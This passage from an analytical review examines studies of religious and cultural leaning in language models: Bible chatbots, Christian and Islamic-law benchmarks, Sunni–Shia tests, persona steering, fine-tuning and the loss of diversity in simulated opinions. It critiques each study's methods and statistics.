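In a second task, the same models wrote a supposedly lost fifth chapter of the Book of Jonah. The book ends with God asking the prophet why he should not pity Nineveh, and Jonah never answers. Most interpreters think Jonah was wrong to be angry. Some postcolonial readers take his side, because Nineveh belonged to Assyria, the empire that would destroy the kingdom of Israel. If the models' writing generally leaned towards progressive theology, some of their chapters might have defended Jonah on these grounds. In nearly all of them, Jonah learns to accept God's mercy. Only Llama 2, in one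 of its two versions, left the conflict between mercy and justice partly open.

The models that wrote modern-sounding commandments mostly followed the dominant reading of a story. Elrod's study therefore gives some support to both the worry that models import values and the worry that they repeat the majority view. It can't fully separate the two, because mercy towards foreigners is both the conventional moral of Jonah and one that liberals like.

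### Bible apps with an evangelical accent

Two years later, a pilot study found the opposite leaning in Bible apps. *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias* (Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues, 2026) examined how four apps answered questions that divide churches. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* lists five chatbots: the apps Bible GPT, Cross Talk, Biblia Chat and Bible Chat, and the general-purpose ChatGPT.

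The researchers asked chatbots six questions, three about biblical theology and three about particular verses, according to Church Times' *Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture* (2026). They disguised their location to appear to be in another country. They graded the answers on criteria such as attention to the author's intent, application to life, and the use of one passage of scripture to explain another.

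Rees Green reports in *Chatbots have 'evangelical' bias, says Bible Society* that the chatbots' answers leaned towards evangelical theology, the strand of Protestantism that stresses personal conversion and the authority of the Bible, and tended to be conservative on sexuality. The chatbots often presented one reading as definitive and rarely mentioned symbolic, sacramental or tradition-based readings.

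This doesn't contradict Elrod's findings, because an app's operator adds a good deal to the underlying model. Bible GPT, for example, learned from non-denominational evangelical Bible studies, so we would expect its answers to lean evangelical. The study is better evidence about what believers encounter in these apps than about any model's default leaning. Toby Beresford of Bible Society, the charity that published the study, says that 25 million people use Bible Chat. Bible Society has an interest in the subject because it is building an AI Bible tool.

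John Stevens, a pastor who wrote about the study in Premier Christianity, thinks the chatbots favour American evangelical theology because the models favour American culture. He fears that users will absorb a narrow right-wing fundamentalism with it. The evidence does not establish this explanation, since an app can also lean evangelical because its operator chose evangelical texts. But if he is right about where the theology comes from, the apps import something Western that is not liberal.

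The conservative answers on sexuality are weak evidence for this, because the Catholic Church, the Orthodox churches and most African Protestants hold similar views. The way the apps interpret the Bible is stronger evidence. For example, an Ethiopian Orthodox woman might ask an app how to interpret scripture. Her church reads it with the early church fathers, the liturgy and its own tradition of commentary. If the app tells her to look for the author's intention and to let scripture interpret scripture, it presents a largely Protestant method as the Christian one. She might still keep all her moral conclusions, as in Mahmood's example of the veil.

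Commercial pressure could produce a third kind of leaning. *Study Warns AI Jesus Chatbots Often Give Unbiblical Answers*, an article on the website Christianity.com, describes research by a professor, Verhoef, on five chatbots that speak as Jesus. Two were vague when asked whether there is a hell. One called it "quite a heavy topic" and moved on to God's love. Verhoef predicts that such chatbots will drift towards whatever theology is most popular, instead of one shaped by a church or the Bible. Wanting customers to come back is reason enough for a company to avoid the subject of hell, though the resulting vagueness can look like liberal theology.

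### Christian graders

Two American Christian organisations have graded general-purpose models by an openly Christian standard. The Gospel Coalition, a network of conservative evangelical churches, published the first test in 2025 through its Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics (apologetics is the defence of the faith). Seven Christian scholars graded seven models' answers to questions that people often search on Google, including "Does God exist?", "Who is Jesus?" and "What is the gospel?"

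*AI Christian Benchmark*, by Michael Graham, reports that DeepSeek R1 and the AI search engine Perplexity both scored 64 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (61), GPT-4o (59), Grok 4 (52), Claude 4 Sonnet (50) and a Llama model from Meta (40). Graham ranks DeepSeek first and Perplexity a close second. Religion Unplugged's *Human Influence Can Shape AI Responses to Theological Questions* quotes him saying on a podcast that DeepSeek had the highest accuracy "far and away", which is hard to reconcile with a tie. The DeepSeek version tested was also small, with eight billion parameters, and DeepSeek had built it on a model from Alibaba.

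The scores measure persuasion more than accuracy about Christianity. Graham sorts the models by whether their answers guide readers towards Christianity, guide them away from it, or give roughly equal room to several religions. Asked whether Jesus rose from the dead, DeepSeek replied that believers consider the resurrection a fact and that many scholars think it highly probable. Llama replied that there is little empirical evidence either way and that belief depends largely on faith. Neither reply misstates what Christians believe. A Muslim panel using the same method would probably have given DeepSeek a lower score, since most Muslims read the Qur'an as denying that Jesus died on the cross.

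In the 2025 summary, two models led readers towards Christianity, three led them away and two gave all sides. In slides from the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark IF20 Presentation 1* (2026), two led readers towards it, two led them away and three gave all sides. One model therefore appears to have moved from leading readers away to giving all sides, a distinction that graders had to draw by judgement.

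Graham attributes the differences to the "alignment teams" that carry out post-training and writes that no other theory can explain the differences. He did not test this, and the products differ in other ways, such as Perplexity searching the web before it answers. Comparisons across developers can address whether it matters that DeepSeek is Chinese.

He recommends that models answer questions about each religion from "the consensus of its adherents" and then offer other perspectives. This defers to the majority and leaves the views of a restorationist or a reformer for afterward. It might not suit the Gospel Coalition either. About half the world's Christians are Catholic, and Catholics and evangelicals have disagreed since the Reformation about how faith and works contribute to salvation, which is a large part of the answer to "What is the gospel?"

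Gloo, a technology company that works with churches, ran a much larger test with contributors from the Bible publisher Biblica and the WinShape Foundation. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) put 807 questions to 20 models. The questions cover seven parts of a good life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. A language model playing a Christian expert in each area graded the answers. On a 100-point scale, scores were about 17 points lower than under Gloo's earlier pluralistic criteria, and 31 points lower for faith.

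Gloo used the same questions for both scores but changed the grading criteria. Skytland and colleagues state that the Christian criteria do not alter what the models produce, so the 17-point drop measures the difference between the two sets of criteria as applied to these answers. A Buddhist or Marxist rubric would very likely have lowered the scores too, because answers written for everyone rarely meet a standard that only some people hold. To show that models are further from Christianity than from other traditions, Gloo would have to write equally demanding rubrics for those traditions and compare the drops in score.

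The scoring method also makes low marks count heavily. Gloo combines scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root:

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary average of 70 but a geometric mean of about 62. Skytland and colleagues defend using the geometric mean on theological grounds, arguing that a person flourishes as a whole and that strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. An answer can also gain credit for bringing faith into a question about something else, for example by treating money as a trust from God. As in the audit of answers that leave religion out, a model can score badly without saying anything false about Christianity.

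Skytland and colleagues use the term "Procedural Secularism" for the models' usual approach, which is to avoid theological commitments, prioritise individual autonomy and well-being, and rely on therapeutic or consensus language. The emphasis on autonomy is liberal. But the test is poorly suited to detecting reformist readings, for two reasons. Its designers avoided culturally polarising topics and disputes between denominations, where reformers and restorationists disagree. And the Christian expert that graded the answers was a language model, so it may share any distortions in how models represent Christianity.

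Both organisations would benefit from a finding that ordinary models serve Christians badly. For the Gospel Coalition it is a reason for developers to take its advice, and for Gloo it is a reason for churches to want something more specialised. That doesn't make the scores wrong, but "theological reliability" in one test and "Christian flourishing" in the other are the sponsors' own measures. Neither shows whether a model gives Christians a false picture of themselves.

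### Four right answers

Tests of Islamic law have an advantage here because the four Sunni schools (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali) differ on many rulings but regard one another as valid, so a question can have more than one correct answer. For *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) wrote 800 multiple-choice questions in Arabic to test whether models prefer one school. Each question asks for "the ruling" on a topic without naming a school. The four options give the four schools' rulings, so all are correct, and a model's choices show which school it defaults to.

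A model with no preference would choose each school about 200 times. The researchers measured departures from this with a chi-squared statistic, where nᵢ is the number of times the model chose school i:

χ² = Σ (nᵢ − 200)² ÷ 200

Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose almost perfectly evenly, with a score of 0.32. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and models built for Arabic speakers chose the Hanafi one 32–33% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues applied a stricter threshold of about 15 because, with 26 models tested, some would look biased by chance. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded it, with a score of 16.06.

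The figures are inconsistent. If GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 285 times out of 800, its statistic is at least 48, however it divided its other 515 answers. The Arabic models should have passed the threshold too. Unless these models left a great many questions unanswered, more of them have a real preference than the paper concludes.

The preferences still don't follow a single pattern, and none of them is liberal as such. The schools can't be ranked from strict to lenient. Hanafi jurists allow an adult woman to contract her own marriage, while the other three schools require a guardian. Hanbali jurists, whose school many people associate with Saudi conservatism, are the most willing to enforce a contract in which the husband promises not to take a second wife. A model that favours Hanbali rulings could therefore be stricter on one question and more favourable to wives on another.

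The reason the Arabic models lean Hanafi is unknown. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that it comes from text from the Gulf, where they say the Hanafi school predominates, but the main Sunni schools in most of the Gulf are Hanbali and Maliki. Hanafi law is strongest in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia, though several Arab states, including Egypt and Jordan, have drawn on it for family law.

An unlabeled Hanbali answer is a problem for a Maliki user even though it involves no Western value. It fails the attribution check because she can't tell which school's ruling she has received. The test made this failure unavoidable because models had to reply with a single letter and could not say that the schools disagree. In an ordinary conversation, the same model might well name all four schools.

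The test can't detect reformist readings because its rulings come from one twentieth-century encyclopedia of the four schools, by Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri. The encyclopedia leaves out contemporary independent reasoning and many minority opinions within the schools, so the options could not include Musawah's view of marriage or a Salafi scholar's objection to following any school.

### Sunni or Shia

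A similar test compares Islam's two main branches. *SectEval* (Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 88 questions in English and Hindi, each with one Sunni and one Shia answer. One question is whether all the Prophet's companions were just, which Sunnis affirm and Shia deny.

Maheshwari and colleagues' main finding is that some models favor the Shia answer in one language and the Sunni answer in another. DeepSeek-V3 chose the Shia answer 56.2% of the time in English, but the Sunni answer 59.7% of the time in Hindi. For GPT-4o, the figures were 51.9% and 55.8%. The researchers warn that a user could get completely different religious advice by switching languages.

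For these two models, that warning is too strong. All four figures are within ten percentage points of an even split, and random answers to 88 questions would fall that close more than 90% of the time. The researchers also ran a McNemar test, which uses only the questions on which a model changed its answer to check whether more changes went one way than the other. GPT-4o switched from Shia to Sunni on 17 questions and from Sunni to Shia on 22. The difference is not significant and, if anything, runs opposite to the headline. DeepSeek-V3's results were similar. Only three of the 15 models shifted significantly. Two small Llama models moved towards Sunni answers in Hindi, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved towards Shia ones.

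When Maheshwari and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering, every model gave mostly Sunni answers in English, and GPT-4o's Sunni share rose from 48.1% to 65.2%. They attribute this to the larger amount of Sunni text. If they are right, asking a model to reason step by step about an open religious question can push its answers towards the majority view, as people who worry about freezing a tradition would predict.

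Models also adapted their answers to the user's stated nationality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the Sunni answer 9.1% of the time when users said they were from Iran, compared with 64.4% when they said they were from Saudi Arabia. This is reasonable for most users from those countries, but not for a Sunni Iranian or a Shia Saudi.

An unbiased score is hard to define. Shia make up roughly 10–15% of Muslims, so a model that chose each branch half the time would treat the two equally but greatly over-represent Shia. Because only one answer is allowed, a model can't give both and say how many Muslims hold each. The Sunni-Shia divide is also not a divide between conservatives and liberals, and both branches have reformers and restorationists.

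### Mistakes and leanings

A model that gets a ruling wrong may be importing a value, borrowing from another school, or just making a mistake. *Sacred or Synthetic* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring plain accuracy. Its FiqhQA test has 120 questions, each with a reference answer for each of the four Sunni schools in both Arabic and English, making 960 answers in all. One question is whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet once did this for the king of Abyssinia. Hanafi and Maliki jurists treat that as a privilege of the Prophet alone, while Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists allow others to do the same.

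GPT-4o was the most accurate of six models, and all six did worse in Arabic than in English. This suggests that asking in a tradition's own language may not bring a more authentic answer.

Atif and colleagues also tested whether models decline to answer when they might be wrong, a practice that Muslim jurists prize. They cite a proverb that whoever says "I don't know" already has half of knowledge. On a tenth of the questions, they told models to admit any doubt and warned that a mistake would send someone to prison. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Fanar, a model from Qatar, were better at declining to answer than GPT-4o, the most accurate model. A believer who can't check the answers may therefore be safer with a more cautious model, even if it is less accurate.

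GPT-4o may have had an advantage in this test because it drafted the questions and reference answers from an encyclopedia of Islamic law and also judged the results. Abdelaal and colleagues object that this makes the evaluation circular. Atif and colleagues had native Arabic speakers review the material, and compared a sample of GPT-4o's judgements with human ones. Agreement was 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic, where 1 is perfect and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The Arabic results therefore deserve less confidence than the English ones.

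None of this suggests that the errors lean liberal. Giving a Hanafi the Shafi'i rule on funerals is a mistake, but it doesn't make the answer more feminist or secular. The wrong answers about Islamic law that Abdelaal and colleagues examined reflected ordinary failures of knowledge and reasoning. Models gave one school's ruling as another's, failed to combine several facts, or mixed up who disagreed with whom.

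Bobby Gruenewald, who runs the Bible app YouVersion, says that even the best models misquote the Bible at least 15% of the time and that some misquote it up to 60% of the time, according to Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO*. Misquotations can carry a slant, but these error rates don't show whether they do.

Most of the legal questions are also unlikely to reveal imported values. About a third of those in IslamicMMLU concern prayer, and others concern ritual purity, fasting and pilgrimage. Family law, where reformers and conservatives disagree most, accounts for 20%, or about 160 of the 800 questions that have four right answers. The test's designers could mark which of the four rulings in each of these is most favourable to the wife and count how often each model picks it. A model that picked it much more than a quarter of the time would be leaning towards equality, but only by selecting among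 classical rulings, none of them foreign in origin, much as Benard recommended.

An earlier benchmark, IslamTrust, comes closest to providing direct evidence that models lean toward secular values. In Maheshwari and colleagues' summary, models agreed with the Sunni consensus on ethics only 66.5% of the time and often fell back on secular norms. But a test that measures agreement with consensus would count a Muslim reformer's answer as a failure along with a secular one. Telling them apart would require someone who knows the reformist literature, because the two can reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

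### The comparison still to make

None of these tests sets reformist readings against restorationist ones. Elrod's had no restorationist task, the Christian benchmarks avoided internal disputes or asked about basic beliefs, and the Islamic ones compared schools and branches. The AllFaith Benchmark, which includes the conversion study, compares religions with one another. The field is also small. The universities behind AllFaith found that only 0.2% of more than 12,000 papers on bias in AI, or about 24, deal with religion, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026).

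A direct test would apply the symmetry check to many pairs of requests in several traditions. In one pair, a Catholic might ask for the best case for ordaining women as deacons, and another might ask for the best case for returning to the Latin Mass. Reformers and restorationists from each tradition would grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them. They would check whether the sources exist, whether the argument follows the tradition's own rules, and whether the model put as much effort into one side as the other.

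The pairs would need careful matching so that a safety rule doesn't affect only one side. The two positions in each pair should also have similar standing, because a model ought to write a better case for a view backed by centuries of scholarship than for one backed by a few recent pamphlets.

Asking a model for a particular argument shows only whether it can make that argument. To find out which criticisms it volunteers, researchers would also ask open questions, such as "What has my community got wrong about our faith?", and count how many of the answers are reformist and how many restorationist. They would need a human baseline, because a tradition's own critics may lean one way. If nine in ten of a community's critics were restorationists, a model that offered equal numbers of reformist and restorationist criticisms would be overrepresenting the reformers.

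Comparing traditions would separate explanations that a test of one religion can't. If models favoured reformers everywhere, including among American evangelicals, a liberal leaning would be the likely cause. If they favoured reformers among Muslims and Hindus but not among American Protestants, that would look more like the double standard Leti Volpp described. Such a test would have to be larger than SectEval, because researchers would need about 400 independent answers for each tradition to measure the reformist share of a model's criticisms to within five percentage points.

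## Experiments that tell a model whose view to give

People who ask a chatbot about religion often say which religion, school or church they mean. If the model's default leaning disappears once they do, surveys of its own values are a poor guide to the answers believers will get. Researchers test this by telling a model whose view to give and comparing its answers with those of real people from that group. A model can match the group's answers on average and still misrepresent the group by giving all its members the same opinion.

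### Ways to steer a model

The easiest way to steer a model is by prompt. A user or operator writes "You are a Hanafi jurist" or "Answer as an average person from Jordan", without changing the model itself.

Fine-tuning is further training on chosen data. A developer might collect thousands of Jordanians' survey answers and adjust the model until it predicts them well. The change lasts and also affects users who never asked for it.

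Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it runs. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, described situations such as a company planning to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They paired each situation with a traditional response and then with a secular one, and averaged the differences in the model's activity. They then added a multiple of this average, v, to the activity h whenever the model faced a new question:

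h′ = h + αv

A larger α pushes the model harder, up to a limit, and a negative α pushes it the other way.

A prompt can also change how a model represents words internally, not just which words it uses. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and measured how it represented 9,493 common words. Without an instruction, words closer to "liberal" were no closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.02). The correlation rose to 0.75 under the liberal instruction. Under the conservative instruction, words closer to "conservative" tended to be closer to "good" (0.79). Eight models from four developers shifted in very similar ways, which suggests that they share much the same picture of a conservative. If that picture is a caricature, switching to another company's model may not correct it.

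### Naming the country

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested steering by prompt on Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used the ten questions behind the World Values Survey map and 40 countries it had covered at least three times since about 1999. Their prompts described "a population of adults", adults living in a named country, or adults living there in a named year. For each question, the model estimated what share of that population would choose each option. The researchers asked ten times and averaged the estimates.

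On the study's version of the map, the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey result. Naming the country cut this error by 61–71%, to between 0.15 units for Gemini and 0.24 for Qwen. The models were most accurate on Iran and least accurate on Thailand. Four of the five countries they placed worst were in East and Southeast Asia, so the errors don't simply reflect a better understanding of the West than of Muslim countries.

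Only part of the default leaning remained. Qwen placed countries too far towards self-expression by 0.118 units, GPT-5.5 by 0.085 and Claude by 0.043, while Gemini showed no such error. On the traditional-secular axis, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 made countries slightly too traditional, by just under 0.05 units, and Qwen made them too secular by 0.067. The complaint that models make everybody more liberal and more secular is therefore true only of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

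A model's position on the map can hide opposite errors on different questions. On a ten-point scale of how justifiable each is, the models' estimates averaged 4.14 for abortion and 4.32 for homosexuality, while real respondents' answers averaged 3.23 and 3.58. The comparison is rough because the two sets of averages weight countries differently. Three of the models came out too traditional overall on the traditional-secular axis, which includes the abortion question. A believer who asks a model what her compatriots think about sexual ethics may therefore get a more liberal picture than the models' positions on the map suggest.

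### Out-of-date pictures

Daryani and colleagues also examined whether the models' answers reflected how countries had changed. For each of the 36 countries that had moved appreciably, they found the survey that a model's undated answers most resembled. On average, that survey was older than the country's latest one by 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Claude. Most of the latest surveys date from 2017 to 2020, so some of the closest matches are from the early 2010s. The method probably overstates the lag, because no match can be later than the latest survey and random errors can therefore only make a model's answers look older.

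Ten countries had moved in a clear direction, and the models reproduced only part of that movement, from 45% for Claude to 68% for Qwen. They also exaggerated the movement of four countries that had barely changed. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt did not bring the answers closer to that survey's results.

Six countries had reversed course: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. This gave 24 cases across the four models. The models' answers turned sharply at the right time in seven of them. Only four passed a stricter test, which also required the answers to cover at least half the real distance around the turn. These were Claude and GPT-5.5 for Japan, GPT-5.5 for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan.

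These errors are relevant to both worries about models and traditions. Most of the countries had shifted towards secular and self-expression values. A model that extends this trend to every society could miss a religious revival, or treat it as a leftover from the past. It would then import a liberal story about progress, even if it described that society's current values fairly well.

A model with outdated information may also tell a believer that her community thinks what it thought ten years ago. A reform that has since won over the majority would still look like a minority view, and so would a restorationist movement that has since grown. The cause may simply be that the model learned from more old text than new. This differs slightly from the freezing that critics of deference describe, in which a model's own answers shrink the minority, but the believer is misinformed either way.

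### Answering as a person

Daryani and colleagues asked models to estimate a population's answers as an outside observer would. A model may be able to estimate Jordanians' answers accurately and still not use that information when a user asks it to speak as a Jordanian.

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of role-play in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. Google's Gemma 4 31B, told to answer as the average person from a country, moved towards that country's position on the map but stopped short of it. Its answers also varied far less than real people's. The researchers then replaced the country's name with short descriptions of individual values, written from real respondents' survey answers. Across ten countries and a range of models, these descriptions usually predicted people's answers to other questions better than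 nationality or traits such as age and education did. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, which are less well represented in training text. Adding a nationality to the descriptions made little difference.

If this carries over to religion, telling a model to answer as "a Catholic" works poorly, and describing what a particular Catholic believes works better. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, had a model write 93,312 detailed personas, one for every combination of settings on ten values, such as religiosity and trust. Without a persona, the model's answers fell in the secular, self-expression corner of the map. With the personas, its answers spread over a much wider area than the world's countries occupy.

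Much of that spread is by design, because the combinations include every extreme. The details the researchers left open are more revealing. When the model chose where its characters lived, it favoured North America and Europe, with the United States first. It also gave more than a fifth of them jobs in education. Likewise, a user who carefully specifies a persona's beliefs about God may get the model's default assumptions about anything the user leaves out.

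### Beliefs that come in bundles

Telling a model to adopt a political persona can greatly change its answers. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models 12 political personas to adopt and 70 questions to answer. The assigned persona accounted for about 88% of the variation in answers about economics and 93% in answers about society, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3%. The persona percentages are high partly because the researchers chose personas from opposite extremes.

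Without a persona, all seven models were on the progressive side of the social axis. Authoritarian personas moved all of them to the authoritarian side on questions about government. The most extreme of these instructions began "Order sanctified, control as salvation" and described human nature as sinful, so some of the caricature came from the prompt. The models also had to choose one of five labels for each answer, so they could not express mixed views.

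They rarely combined left-wing economics with traditional social values, even when asked for both in small trials. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found a similar gap in eight Gemma and Qwen models. Larger models kept the personas further apart, but most models did not become more authoritarian on social questions when given an authoritarian-left persona. Catholic social teaching defends workers and the poor alongside a traditional view of the family, so it is close to the combination the models had trouble producing. A model told to speak as a Catholic bishop might still manage it, since its training data includes a lot of bishops' writing.

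Dang and colleagues found that beliefs are also bundled in a model's internal activity. They pushed three small models along one axis of the cultural map and measured how far the models moved along the other:

entanglement = unintended movement ÷ intended movement

A score of 0 would mean the push affected only the intended axis, but the models scored between 0.72 and 0.81. Combining the push with a prompt about the country lowered the scores to between 0.53 and 0.74. A developer who tried to make one of these models more traditional would therefore also make it less favourable to self-expression.

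This bundling is partly accurate, because traditional countries tend to score low on self-expression. But the correlation between the two axes across countries is only 0.47, so one axis accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. Musawah's case for equal marriage is devout and egalitarian, and most of the Moroccan Muslims in the Pew survey supported a woman's choice about the veil but not equal inheritance for daughters. A single scale from traditional to liberal can't reproduce both of those answers.

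### Training towards the majority

One possible fix for these problems is to fine-tune a model on real people's answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, including Jordan, Morocco, Nigeria and Tunisia. They then had the models play 80 other respondents from each country and answer 31 questions. The prompts gave each person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status, but not their religion.

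The researchers scored the models on alignment and diversity, both of which depend on how similar two answers are. For a question with ordered options, the similarity of answers a and b is

S(a, b) = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (number of options − 1)

For other questions, S is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. The two scores, multiplied by 100, are then

alignment = average of S(model's answer as a person, that person's real answer)

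diversity = average of 1 − S(model's answer as one person, model's answer as someone from another country)

Suppose three people from different countries answer a four-option question with 2, 2 and 4. Before fine-tuning, the model answers 1, 3 and 3 for them. Each answer is one step off, so each similarity is 1 − 1/3 and alignment is 67. The three pairs of model answers are two, two and zero steps apart, so diversity is (2/3 + 2/3 + 0) ÷ 3, or 44, the same as among the real people. After fine-tuning, the model answers 2 for everyone. Alignment rises to 78 because two of the answers are exactly right, but diversity falls to 0, and the answer for the person who chose 4 is two steps off instead of one.

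Fine-tuning had a similar effect on all six models. Alignment rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity, already below the real respondents' 37.9, fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11. The models gave the most common human answer about 40% of the time before fine-tuning and 46–58% of the time afterward. Real people gave it 50% of the time.

On four-option questions, each option made up between 21% and 29% of the training answers, so the training data did not cause the uniformity. Leaving out Americans and Australians did not prevent the loss of diversity. A developer could therefore collect a wide range of believers' opinions and still produce a model whose answers reflect very few of them.

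The surviving answer wasn't always the majority's or the liberal one. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 54% of real respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time. That answer is near the middle of the scale, so it is never very far from what most people said, which raises the alignment score.

Zhang and colleagues always recorded a model's most likely answer. If a model gives one option a 60% chance for every Nigerian, this method records that option 100% of the time. The method can't explain the loss of diversity, because the researchers recorded the original models' answers the same way, but it probably makes the loss look more complete than it would to users. Their figures are also more mixed than their claim that fine-tuning harmed a poorly represented group of Nigerians across all the model families.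 With the full training data, alignment with this group fell in three models, by as much as 27%, and rose in the other three. It fell in all six only when the training data left out Americans and Australians.

The study is indirect evidence about dissent within a tradition, because its diversity score compares people from different countries. A model that gave one answer for every Moroccan and another for every Uruguayan could score well without representing any disagreement among Moroccans.

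### Blurred groups and caricatures

Comparing simulated people with real ones gives more direct evidence of what happens within groups. In the US General Social Survey, political views account for about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that the figure is 60–69% among Americans simulated by models. The paper calls this result a caricature and contrasts it with the common worry that models blur the differences between groups.

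But a loss of disagreement within groups could produce the same figures. Suppose the variation between political groups is 1 and the variation within them is 9, so politics accounts for 10% of the total. If a model reproduces each group's average correctly but cuts the variation within groups to 0.5, politics accounts for 67% of the total (1/1.5), even though the groups are no further apart.

Other studies find the same loss of variety. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large experiment in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports an experiment on affordable housing in which a model could misjudge each party's supporters and still reproduce an average effect, because its errors partly cancelled out. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) traces the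 problem to training, which rewards common expressions over rare ones, producing an "average persona". If so, models are most likely to miss opinions that few people write down, whether reformist or restorationist.

Stereotypes can also affect which language a model uses for a persona. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models playing Hispanic people used a language other than English in up to 10.5% of self-descriptions and biographies, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

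*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports human ratings of Muslim, Hindu, Christian and Buddhist personas, along with political and gender ones. Religion was the hardest category, and the Buddhist personas generally did worst. On the Muslim persona, even GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, which were among the better performers, got full agreement from most raters on only 53% of their answers. Partial agreement counted as failure. The scoring could also penalise an accurate portrayal of a dissenter, because most raters would not fully agree that a Muslim would say what only a few Muslims say.

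*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that models can predict the views of large, mixed groups better than human judges can, because the models have read text from so many of the subgroups. People remain better judges of close-knit groups about which a model has little information. By this reasoning, a model might describe the range of opinion among the world's Catholics better than a typical Catholic could, but describe the views of a small monastic order badly.

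Abels and colleagues restore some of the missing variety by calculation. If a model gives option k the probability p, and r is that option's number on the scale, they replace p with a new probability q:

q ∝ p^(1/T) × exp(βr)

Setting T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly over the options. That alone would move the average answer towards the middle of the scale, so the researchers choose β to keep the average where it was. They set T by comparing the model's answers with real people's on other questions, and the adjusted answers then varied about as much as real ones. The method needs survey data from real people, and it restores only the distribution of answers, so a user can learn from it that a fifth of a community disagrees with the majority, but not what the dissenters argue.

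### Whether a persona lasts

A persona that starts out accurate may fade during a conversation. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), simulated Republicans and Democrats drifted towards the view the same model gave when assigned no party, even when no unaffiliated speaker took part in the debate.

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, staged ten-round debates between a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral speaker. The simplest prompt introduced the neutral speaker only as "Sam, an American". The debates covered topics such as abortion and gun violence, and were run with five models, most of them small. The Democrat and the neutral speaker mostly held their positions, while the Republican moved towards the Democrat.

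This drift may have causes other than a default leaning. The neutral speaker tended to side with the Democrat, so the Republican was usually outnumbered. The researchers also asked for closing statements that reflected any change of opinion, and the Republican shifted more when told that the closing statement was due. When Republicans were paired with each other, their views became more extreme in some debates. A persona's views may therefore depend on the other speakers as well as on the underlying model.

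*PoliticsBench* (2026), a more recent test, put eight models through four stages of role-play, and none moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point political scale. But it tracked each model's own leaning, which was to the left for seven of the eight, so it shows that the models' default leanings are stable but doesn't show whether an assigned persona is. Tone seems less stable. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that over conversations of 100 turns, sarcastic personas became less hostile and cold ones warmer, as each model returned towards its usual manner.

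These experiments used party supporters and tones of voice, so they don't show whether a religious persona would drift. But a change in tone can also change the doctrine a persona expresses. If a user asks for a stern Salafi preacher and the persona becomes a kindly counsellor after fifty turns, the warnings about sin may disappear along with the sternness.

### What national averages cannot show

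The studies by Daryani and Zhang both rely on the World Values Survey, which is a limited guide to religious traditions. Some of the most relevant questions are missing where they matter most. Daryani and colleagues dropped a question for any country where half or more of the respondents in some year had no recorded answer. For Egypt, this removed the importance of God, abortion and homosexuality. Turkey lost abortion and homosexuality, and Iraq lost five of the 13 components that determine a country's position. The models' accuracy on these countries therefore says little about the subjects on which reformers and restorationists disagree most. (Iran, where the models did best, lost only the question about signing petitions.)

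Averages also hide disagreement. On a ten-point question, a country where half the people answer 1 and half answer 10 has the same average as one where half answer 5 and half answer 6. Daryani and colleagues asked the models for whole distributions of answers but compared only the averages. They published the models' answers, so other researchers could check whether the models reproduced the disagreement.

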